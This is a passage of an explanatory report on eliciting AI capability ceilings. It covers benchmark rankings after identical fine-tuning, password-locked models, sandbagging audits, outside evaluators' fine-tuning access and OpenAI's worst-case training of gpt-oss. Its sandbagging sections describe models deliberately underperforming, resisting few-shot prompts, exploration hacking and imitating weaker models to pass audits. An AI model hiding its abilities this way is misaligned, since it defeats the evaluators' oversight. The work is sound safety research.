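| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 3 |

The smaller Qwen3 model overtook the 7-billion-parameter one, as the test had predicted. This is more informative than correctly ranking a large model above a small one, but a random guess would put three models in the right order one time in six.

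Scores also depend on how the pairs are made. When the team used the best and worst of 32 natural answers to each question, even strong models did poorly. When a model instead rewrote one passage to introduce an error, base models with 30 and 235 billion parameters scored almost the same, 79.2 and 80.6 per cent, perhaps because the edits were easy to spot. In the final test, some models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the score also reflects something other than judgement, such as whether a model gives a usable answer.

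Li and colleagues accept that a model may recognise a good answer without being able to write one, even after training. They therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good post-training results. An evaluator could ask a closed model to choose between answers, but post-training would already have affected its choices. The study tested only base models.

### Giving every model the same training

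A model may score well on a test because its developer included similar tasks in the pre-training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leakage, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. They do not consider it cheating, but it can make one family of models look better than another when the only advantage is more training on such tasks.

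Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. After this adjustment, they found that most sudden improvements with scale disappeared, including some that the choice of scoring measure could not explain. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. They used 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, on subjects including language, science, maths and medicine. For each model and benchmark, they trained a LoRA for five epochs on up to 50,000 examples, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

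Without this training, rankings on two benchmarks had an average tau of 0.52, which means they disagreed on about 24 per cent of model pairs. After training, the average tau was 0.76 and the disagreement fell to 12 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

These figures compare one benchmark with another, not the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning, so a tau of 0.76 does not mean that prompted scores predict fine-tuned scores that well. In principle, two benchmarks could rank models identically after fine-tuning even if that ranking differed greatly from the ones they gave before.

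Zhang and colleagues publish the full ranking of 61 models on NQ-Open before and after fine-tuning. NQ-Open is a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. The table shows where some of the models ranked.

| Model | Place before training | Place after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 4 |
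| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33 | 48 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 36 | 49 |

Before training, a version of GPT-2 from 2019 ranked above Qwen1.5-14B on NQ-Open, although Qwen1.5-14B has about nine times as many parameters. Of the 1,830 pairs of models in the two printed rankings, 465 (25 per cent) changed order after training, which gives a tau of about 0.49. The count is approximate because the team rearranged models whose scores did not differ significantly, to bring the NQ-Open ranking closer to that of another benchmark. NQ-Open is also an extreme case, because its ranking before training agreed least with those of the other benchmarks. Its average tau with them was 0.23 before training and 0.74 afterwards.

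The team's choice of benchmarks may have made rankings look more consistent than they are. They left out five benchmarks on which more than 20 per cent of models did not improve after training, and another whose direct ranking of models ran opposite to the rankings on nearly all the others. They attribute the reversed ranking to an unusual prompt template. An evaluator testing a new and difficult capability might face either problem and could not simply drop the test.

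### Why size makes ranking easier

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none could have seen in pre-training. Ranking the base models by this measure agreed well with their fine-tuned rankings on the benchmarks, with an average tau of 0.78, or an error of about 11 per cent. In Zeng's study, next-token perplexity had an error of over 60 per cent.

The difference probably comes from which models were compared. Zhang's largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models tend to be better at both predicting text and learning tasks. Zeng's versions were all the same size and differed in training data and method.

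Another of Zhang's analyses supports this explanation. A single factor explained 70 per cent of the variation in the models' benchmark scores before fine-tuning and 86 per cent afterwards, and models with more pre-training compute scored higher on it. Fine-tuned rankings may therefore agree largely because models with more pre-training compute do better on everything.

Perplexity was much less useful for instruction-tuned models, with a tau of 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A predictor that works on base models may therefore fail on the post-trained versions of closed models that evaluators test.

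### Familiarity with the format

Rankings change after fine-tuning partly because models learn the answer format, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. Models that already follow the format benefit little from this, so others can overtake them.

Examples in the prompt also show the format, so few-shot rankings should agree better with fine-tuned rankings than zero-shot rankings do. Zhang and colleagues used no examples in their direct tests, so we can't tell from their results how much of the change a few-shot prompt would have removed. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, two of the three few-shot scores still poorly predicted how the fine-tuned models ranked on the same task.

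Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a two-stage version of train-before-test that needs only one labelled example.

1. The model practises on one solved problem with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model answers the test questions 32 times each, without seeing the correct answers. The training program treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

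If 20 of the 32 attempts at a question give 14 and the rest give other numbers, the program rewards 14 even if it is wrong. The method therefore works only if the model's most common answers are often right. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time.

With both stages, the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The models had trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the team checked whether they had merely adapted to those questions. Several models trained on half of MATH500 scored nearly the same on that half as on the other.

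Wang and Heckel also compared base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B originally reported scores an average of 27 points higher than the base model's. This lead almost disappeared after every model received the new training. The MATH500 results for a smaller Llama model, which already had some extra training on maths, show how misleading the starting score can be.

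| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Reported score | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But their method does more than teach the format, because it is itself reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that produced several of the fine-tuned versions. We would expect such training to help the base model catch up, so the result does not show that the model lacked only practice with the format. The result does fit Yue and colleagues' view that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it can already produce. The reported scores also came from other papers, whose test settings may have differed.

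Versions trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead. If only one of two models has learned from a stronger teacher, they may rank differently after a short round of identical training than they would if both had learned from the same teacher.

The choice of training data can affect rankings too, so two evaluators who train on different data could disagree about which model can reach the higher score. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 solutions from one of four datasets, its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their own method uses a single labelled example, and changing that example moved the score by less than 1 point.

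### Models that are harder to fine-tune

A few-shot ranking can also differ from the ranking after fine-tuning if some models respond less well to fine-tuning than others. Springer and colleagues argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that more pre-training can cause this. If so, a later checkpoint might score higher than an earlier one with few-shot prompting but lower after fine-tuning.

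Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to create this resistance deliberately, so that a developer can release a model's weights without letting others easily adapt it. After a short warm-up, they select the 70 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, update only those in pre-training, and leave the rest at their random starting values. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps secret which ones it trained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups, and the team argues that changing the untrained weights disrupts what the model learned in pre-training.

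They tested this on two small models, including one with the TinyLlama design and about 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives that model's accuracy in per cent before and after full fine-tuning.

| Task | Ordinary pre-training | With the secret selection |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.7 → 83.1 | 50.8 → 76.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.6 → 79.4 | 50.7 → 63.8 |
| MNLI | 36.8 → 71.2 | 32.8 → 59.5 |
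| RTE | 52.7 → 54.2 | 53.8 → 46.6 |

On QNLI, the two models had almost identical scores before training but differed by nearly 16 points afterwards.

These tests provide little evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim that their method preserves the base model's abilities. SST-2, QNLI and RTE each have two possible answers, so both models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. Freezing 30 per cent of the weights may have produced a weaker model, which would also do worse after fine-tuning. A better test would use tasks on which both models did well before fine-tuning.

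Fine-tuning only the selected weights often gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the team's explanation. It also means that someone who obtained the secret selection, or found another way to train around the untouched weights, might get a higher score from the same model than ordinary fine-tuning does.

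## Experiments on models trained to hide what they can do

When an ordinary model does badly on a few-shot test, nobody knows how close its score is to the best it could have achieved. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring a model's ability and then training the model to hide it. They can then try prompts, fine-tuning and other methods and see how much of the original score each one recovers.

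Suppose a model sorts 90 per cent of the council's messages correctly, and a researcher trains it to sort only 40 per cent correctly unless the prompt contains a password. If a few-shot prompt without the password raises the score to 50 per cent, the prompt has recovered 10 of the 50 hidden points, or 20 per cent. If fine-tuning raises the score to 88 per cent, it has recovered 48 points, or 96 per cent. The score with the password also comes from prompting, so it is only a lower bound on what the model could score after fine-tuning.

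### How to lock a model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters to hide what they can do.

1. They fine-tuned a capable base model to do the task well. This is the strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much weaker base model to imitate the strong model's answers. The result attempts the task but often fails.
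3. They went back to the capable base model and trained it on both sets of answers. When a problem x appeared alone, the target was the weak model's answer. When the password came before and after x, the target was the strong model's answer.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80 per cent of the prompts paired with weak answers, the team included a wrong password, such as a list of chess moves or a remark about swordfish. Without these wrong passwords, the model might have learned to respond to any odd text around the problem.

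The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A fifth, artificial task used tiny models that the team could train from scratch.

### What a few demonstrations restored

For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. The correct letter on a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information, and a model that guesses will give it a quarter of the time, so one example hardly distinguishes strong answers from weak ones.

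The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the team trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, it did better than Llama-7B but often scored well below its level with the password, no matter how many answers it trained on. The team points out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the program-critique task, even good reference critiques left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well, but critiques written by the strong model closed the gap.

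Training on one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Demonstrations from one branch of maths restored performance on the others, even when each branch had its own password, though the results for MMLU varied by subject. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, although those answers were no better than what the locked model already produced. This suggests that some of the locks were fragile, but the team found the effect too small to explain much of the recovery from good demonstrations.

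### When reinforcement learning failed

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, using only a check on whether each answer was correct. In their simplest method, they had the model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and critiques, provided the weak model was good enough to start from.

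Reinforcement learning worked much less well on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that solves so few of the problems that there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. It also failed when the team had trained the model to produce random tokens instead of weak answers. Fine-tuning first on a few answers from a somewhat better model often helped, because reinforcement learning then had some successes to reinforce.

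A model that deliberately underperforms could exploit the same weakness by never trying a good strategy where training might reward it. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

### Why examples in the prompt cannot rule out concealment

Greenblatt and colleagues did not test whether few-shot prompting could unlock their models. They considered the models poorly suited to testing prompts because the team had made no special effort to make them resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training). Their MMLU prompts always included one solved example, and the locked model still answered badly, but the team had trained it to answer badly after exactly that kind of prompt.

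Even in better few-shot experiments, a model that hides an ability could give weak answers after solved examples, because the examples are part of the prompt it uses to determine whether to show the ability. A trainer can also easily teach the model to ignore examples by putting correct examples before weak answers in the training data.

In the extreme case, the model gives weak answers to every prompt that lacks the password. Its few-shot score stays at the weak model's level whether the prompt contains five examples or 5,000, while its ceiling is at least as high as its score with the password. An evaluator could not expect to guess the password, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token passwords.

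Few-shot prompts sometimes work even when the labels in the examples are shuffled, which suggests that part of their effect comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Showing this doesn't help if the model can already identify the kind of answer required and is withholding it. Fine-tuning instead raises the probability of a good answer on the prompts where the model would have given a bad one.

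Few-shot prompts may still get past a lock, and one that does proves that the model has the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on tougher ones made by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing, instead of only teaching it weak answers. The prompting techniques included solved examples and a pre-written start to the model's answer.

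Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on code, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would therefore have trusted it too much. Hofstätter and colleagues advise fine-tuning wherever possible, and found that combining techniques improves the results. Evaluators who can only send prompts should therefore try solved examples and, where the service allows it, a pre-written start to the model's answer, both separately and together.

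### A lock built to withstand few-shot prompts

How well a password lock withstands few-shot examples depends on the prompts used to train it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows this with much larger models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed without a password, and the other team had to identify those two.

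The team that prepared the models made Cedar, one of the underperformers, by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the output probabilities of its 8-billion-parameter relative. The password was three tokens that the original model had never used. Early locked models, trained only on default prompts, improved a great deal when given a few solved examples. The team therefore varied the instructions in the training prompts and included two or five solved examples in some of them. These examples were all school maths problems, and maths prompts made up only a tenth of the training data in total, but the finished model resisted prompting on quite different tasks.

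The other underperformer, Oak, came from the same original model and hid its ability only in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Its password was a two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the prompt's tool descriptions. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Model and task | Without password | With password | Original model |
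|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37 | 45 | 49 |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31 | 58 | 56 |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28 | 41 | 56 |

The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to test the models without training them. It tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising gains. Cedar, which had been trained to hide its ability, gained less than two honest models did. Taylor and colleagues pool the different prompts in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of solved examples, but no prompting strategy reliably recovered the hidden scores. The auditors put the chance that Cedar was underperforming at 25 per cent and judged it the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

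Prompting raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 8 points, and the auditors rightly became suspicious. But that test has only 78 exercises, so with one attempt at each, a score near 30 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. Honest models showed gains of similar size from prompts unrelated to the task. If an evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the best score, some of the gain will be noise.

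### One demonstration against many prompts

In the second round, the auditors had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. For each task, they trained on a single successful transcript from a stronger Anthropic model for many epochs and kept the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the password on every task they tried, and they raised their estimate of the probability that it was underperforming to 96 per cent. They ran out of time to train Oak on capture the flag, but when the researchers trained it after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

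That gain is nearly three times the 13 points that the password unlocks, and would put Oak at about 63 per cent, above the original model's 56. Part of the difference may be restored ability that the locking process had damaged, since Oak did worse than the original even with the password. Format probably matters too, because Oak often failed by using the wrong field name in its tool calls, which a single correct transcript could fix. The team that built Oak noted that a more forgiving parser might have removed the gap without any training. Choosing the best version by its score on the test also makes the gain look larger.

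A large gain in score after training does not prove that a model was hiding its ability. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the moves in the demonstration, and most models reached nearly 100 per cent. One honest model also gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond after training on one transcript. This matters less to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, because the higher score counts whether the model was hiding its ability or needed better elicitation.

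Training a model on one task did not always recover its hidden ability on another. Training Cedar on one GPQA Diamond transcript raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its noughts and crosses score to 100 per cent. Training Oak on reasoning problems improved it at those problems but not at capture the flag. An evaluator who trains a model on a harmless task to avoid training it on a dangerous one could therefore miss an ability that the model hides only on dangerous tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover either one's hidden ability, though it had worked in some earlier studies.

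### Artificial locks and natural underperformance

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers deliberately trained the models to hide their abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why this kind of hiding may be easier to undo than hiding that arises naturally. Their models had trained on good answers to the same kind of problem, so the good behaviour was easier to recover. The rule for hiding it was also simple, since the model only had to check for a password. The weak models had learned from strong answers too, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to reward than it might find in practice.

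They tested part of this objection on the artificial task, in which a transformer applies two functions in turn to four numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning, but still fairly few. These transformers had only 18 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model whose underperformance arose in pre-training.

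In other respects, artificial locks may be harder to undo or detect. Taylor and colleagues trained the rule directly into the weights, so their models did not have to reason about when to fail. A model that had to work this out in writing might reveal that it was failing on purpose. In a practice round, the team had locked one model by training it on answers from another model told to make plausible mistakes. The locked model made obviously deliberate errors, and the researchers later found that an ordinary instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest reliably restored its coding performance. A better prompt may also be enough when a model underperforms because it misreads the format or tends to refuse requests.

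The objection weakens the results on training more than those on prompting. One model whose hidden ability no prompt reveals is enough to show that failed prompts do not prove inability, even if that model is artificial. Relying on training to reveal hidden ability means assuming that training will also work on models unlike the few tested so far. Taylor and colleagues built both of their final underperformers from the same original model. Redwood Research argues that success against several kinds of lock would make this assumption more reasonable, especially with a good theory of why training works. But researchers can only build these tests around abilities they already know how to bring out.

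### When prompting is enough

The essay from Redwood Research describes when a developer could rely on prompts alone. The developer would use a helpful-only model, which is trained to carry out requests, including harmful ones. The developer would list the ways the model might underperform and show that this training had probably removed most of them. For example, a general reluctance to help with dangerous tasks would show up during training and disappear. Sandbagging might remain, because a model could sandbag only on a few important tasks that the training never covered, so the developer would also have to show that sandbagging was unlikely.

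Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores continue the trend from earlier models, and its strengths and weaknesses form a normal pattern. The auditing game casts doubt on the third. Cedar, a sandbagging model, looked normal because it copied a real, weaker model across many tasks. The auditors were also 95 per cent sure that another model was underperforming, but it was not sandbagging. It was an 8-billion-parameter model padded with 300 layers that did nothing, to make it look nine times as large.

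The argument that models are unable to sandbag is also getting weaker. When the essay appeared, its author did not think that models could sandbag selectively. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which frontier models imitated less capable ones and behaved differently under evaluation. These abilities do not show that a model is sandbagging, but developers can no longer assume that it is unable to.

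If the developer cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely, Redwood Research recommends fine-tuning on the specific capability. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms in training, and the training then removes the behaviour. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten dangerous tasks, including collusion between models, but trains it on only five of the others. A model that sandbags only on collusion would not do so in training, so the training would not remove the behaviour and the model would still fail the collusion task. Oak did much the same with capture the flag.

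Even training on the right task needs demonstrations as good as the model's best work, or someone who can recognise such work. People may be unable to provide either when the model is better at the task than they are. A model might also notice that it did not write a demonstration, predict the rest of it well, and still underperform when it writes its own answers. The essay suggests making this harder by mixing the model's text with human completions at irregular points, so that the model cannot tell which parts it will have to imitate. People could counter exploration hacking by proposing a strategy, telling the model to follow it and checking that it does.

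## Who can fine-tune frontier models, and what evaluators do without it

Evaluators can follow the advice to fine-tune a model only if its developer lets outsiders train it. As of late 2026, Google sells fine-tuning for some of its smaller models, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which never included its strongest models.

### The models customers can train

OpenAI began to wind down its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026, when it stopped taking training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped taking them from customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a version of either trained on the last day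 will work for little more than a week.

These models are also far from the frontier. The tunable version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, the same model it recommends to users of GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model.

Customers had few methods to choose from. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a method, available only for the GPT-4.1 family, that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the only model open to reinforcement learning in May 2026 was o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, so the service apparently no longer offers reinforcement fine-tuning.

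Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and offers slightly more fine-tuning access than OpenAI does. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the original GPT-5, from August 2025, for reinforcement fine-tuning in a private preview. Microsoft also planned to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, after OpenAI's own shutdown.

Google is making more of its models available for fine-tuning. On 22 June 2026, Google Cloud announced a public preview of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Flash-Lite had been generally available since 7 May, so customers waited six to seven weeks to train it. On 20 November, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it also lists a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. By the autumn,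 it was also previewing reinforcement fine-tuning, in which customers supply the scoring method, either Python code or another model.

Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning access. In 2024 it let customers fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Results from a model that old and small would be weak evidence about Anthropic's current models.

### What a tuning service leaves out

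Results from a fine-tuning service show what its customers could achieve, but they poorly predict what someone who stole the weights could do.

Microsoft discloses that it uses LoRA, but not the rank or which matrices it trains. Customers can set the batch size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the pre-training learning rate, but they aren't told that rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the settings as the number of passes, a multiplier on a recommended learning rate, and the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights). LoRA's results depend on both the learning rate and which layers are trained. A customer can search for a good multiplier but cannot check or change which layers the service trains.

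Fine-tuning can also remove the reasoning that makes a model strong. Google Cloud said that supervised fine-tuning of the Gemini 2.5 models omits the thinking process, and suggested turning thinking off or setting it to its lowest level when using the tuned model. That advice makes sense for the council's messages. On a hard maths problem, though, a tuned model that answers at once could easily score below the original model with a good prompt and time to think. Both scores are lower bounds on the ceiling, and the tuned score would then be the looser one.

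Restrictions on the format and length of training data make it harder to fine-tune models for long tasks. OpenAI's preference training accepts only single-turn conversations, but an agent breaking into a practice system may take dozens of turns. Google limited each Gemini 2.5 training example to 131,072 tokens, which a long agent transcript can exceed.

Safety checks also make it harder to fine-tune models for tests of dangerous capabilities. After a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, such as instructions for illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. An evaluator who trains a model to answer questions about weapons would probably trigger the block. They could train it on harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the model might still refuse the dangerous tasks, and its score would then reflect the refusals.

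All this makes a failed fine-tune hard to interpret, as with the GPT-3.5 model that could not learn to add terms of two sequences. Once OpenAI retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. OpenAI's wind-down does reduce the risk of customers training a model for harm. It covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still arrange access for an evaluator privately.

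### What outside evaluators receive

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arrangements between developers and evaluators into three access levels. Each level sets out what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Higher levels include everything in the lower ones.

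| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a version trained not to refuse, safety filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data without filtering, token probabilities, control over sampling | Detailed test methods and model settings | At least 20 business days |
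| AL3, white-box | Fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, internal activations and gradients | Full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Both AL2 and AL3 include fine-tuning. Evaluators choose the data at AL2, and at AL3 they also choose the loss function, which determines what counts as an error during training. The choice of loss can affect the highest capability they measure, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

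In practice, evaluators have mostly had black-box access and less time than the table suggests. The evaluation company Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such a statement gives an evaluator little to check. Evaluators have had more access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked.

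Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the current state of the art because developers have provided each kind of access in it before, but their example for fine-tuning is a 2023 method that was open to the public. This is weak evidence that evaluators can get unfiltered training of a new frontier model, and OpenAI has since begun closing its public fine-tuning service. Charnock and colleagues also report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Their account relies on public information, so private arrangements may allow more access.

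They argue that developers could offer AL2 today. An evaluator with fine-tuning access might leak a training set or a way around the safeguards, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. The developer can limit these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers, logging what evaluators do and having them sign confidentiality agreements. Their argument seems right about security, since the evaluator never holds the weights. The demand on staff time may be harder to avoid, especially just before a release.

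Neither more time nor deeper access can fully replace the other. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones, so getting fine-tuning access in the final week before release would help little. Token probabilities are easier to provide than fine-tuning, and they reduce sampling noise, so evaluators need fewer samples. But they do not solve the problem of scores near chance, where the probability of the correct answer can also stay flat.

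### The EU Code of Practice

Some of these choices become commitments for developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues say the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their own interpretation, these three standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

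They draw on four parts of the Code.

- **Measure 3.5** covers monitoring after release. Outside evaluators should get the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same for full risk assessments.
- **Appendix 3.2** deals with elicitation. They read it as allowing developers to offer further access, such as training with a custom loss function, to reduce the risk of weak elicitation or undetected sandbagging.
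- **Appendix 3.3** requires tests of whether safety mitigations hold up under attack. They conclude that evaluators may need to fine-tune the model for this.
- **Appendix 3.4** covers resources. Evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method, and 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

On this reading, a developer could meet the minimum standard without letting any outsider fine-tune its model. AL1 includes a version trained not to refuse, which removes one common cause of low scores, but evaluators still can't train the model on the task itself. Evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less than the 20 days.

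### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Developers can train their own models however they like. The most detailed public example is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing its weights, using a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

Any estimate of a capability ceiling must assume a budget. The study assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch.

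The team first trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model for two kinds of harm.

For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning. Its training data included public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. The team added the protocols because, in early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

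For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal with standard hacking tools. They kept professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. Since solutions to many challenges are online, the team blocked the sites that contained them.

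Training raised many of the biology scores substantially, most clearly on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model refused every question and scored zero, but the trained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The prompted score of zero was therefore no evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

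| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | Within noise of three models |
| TroubleshootingBench, unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher, as it was before training |
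| Four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

On professional hacking challenges, the gain was small enough to be noise, and the trained model stayed below o3. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast with biology, where most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and it had already been trained extensively on tasks that expose them.

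The team tried other methods on the hacking challenges, including supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, but none added more than 4 points to gpt-oss's score. In the auditing game, a single successful transcript added about 35 points to Oak's score on similar exercises. We would expect this difference if gpt-oss, unlike Oak, had little hidden ability in this area.

They also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges at least once. Retries of the same challenge tend to fail in the same way, so the team fitted

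pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α is lower when attempts are more alike. If p were 10 per cent, independent attempts (α = 1) would reach 75 per cent after about 14 tries, but an α of 0.5 would raise that to about 170. For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367. An attacker searching public code for flaws could afford that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

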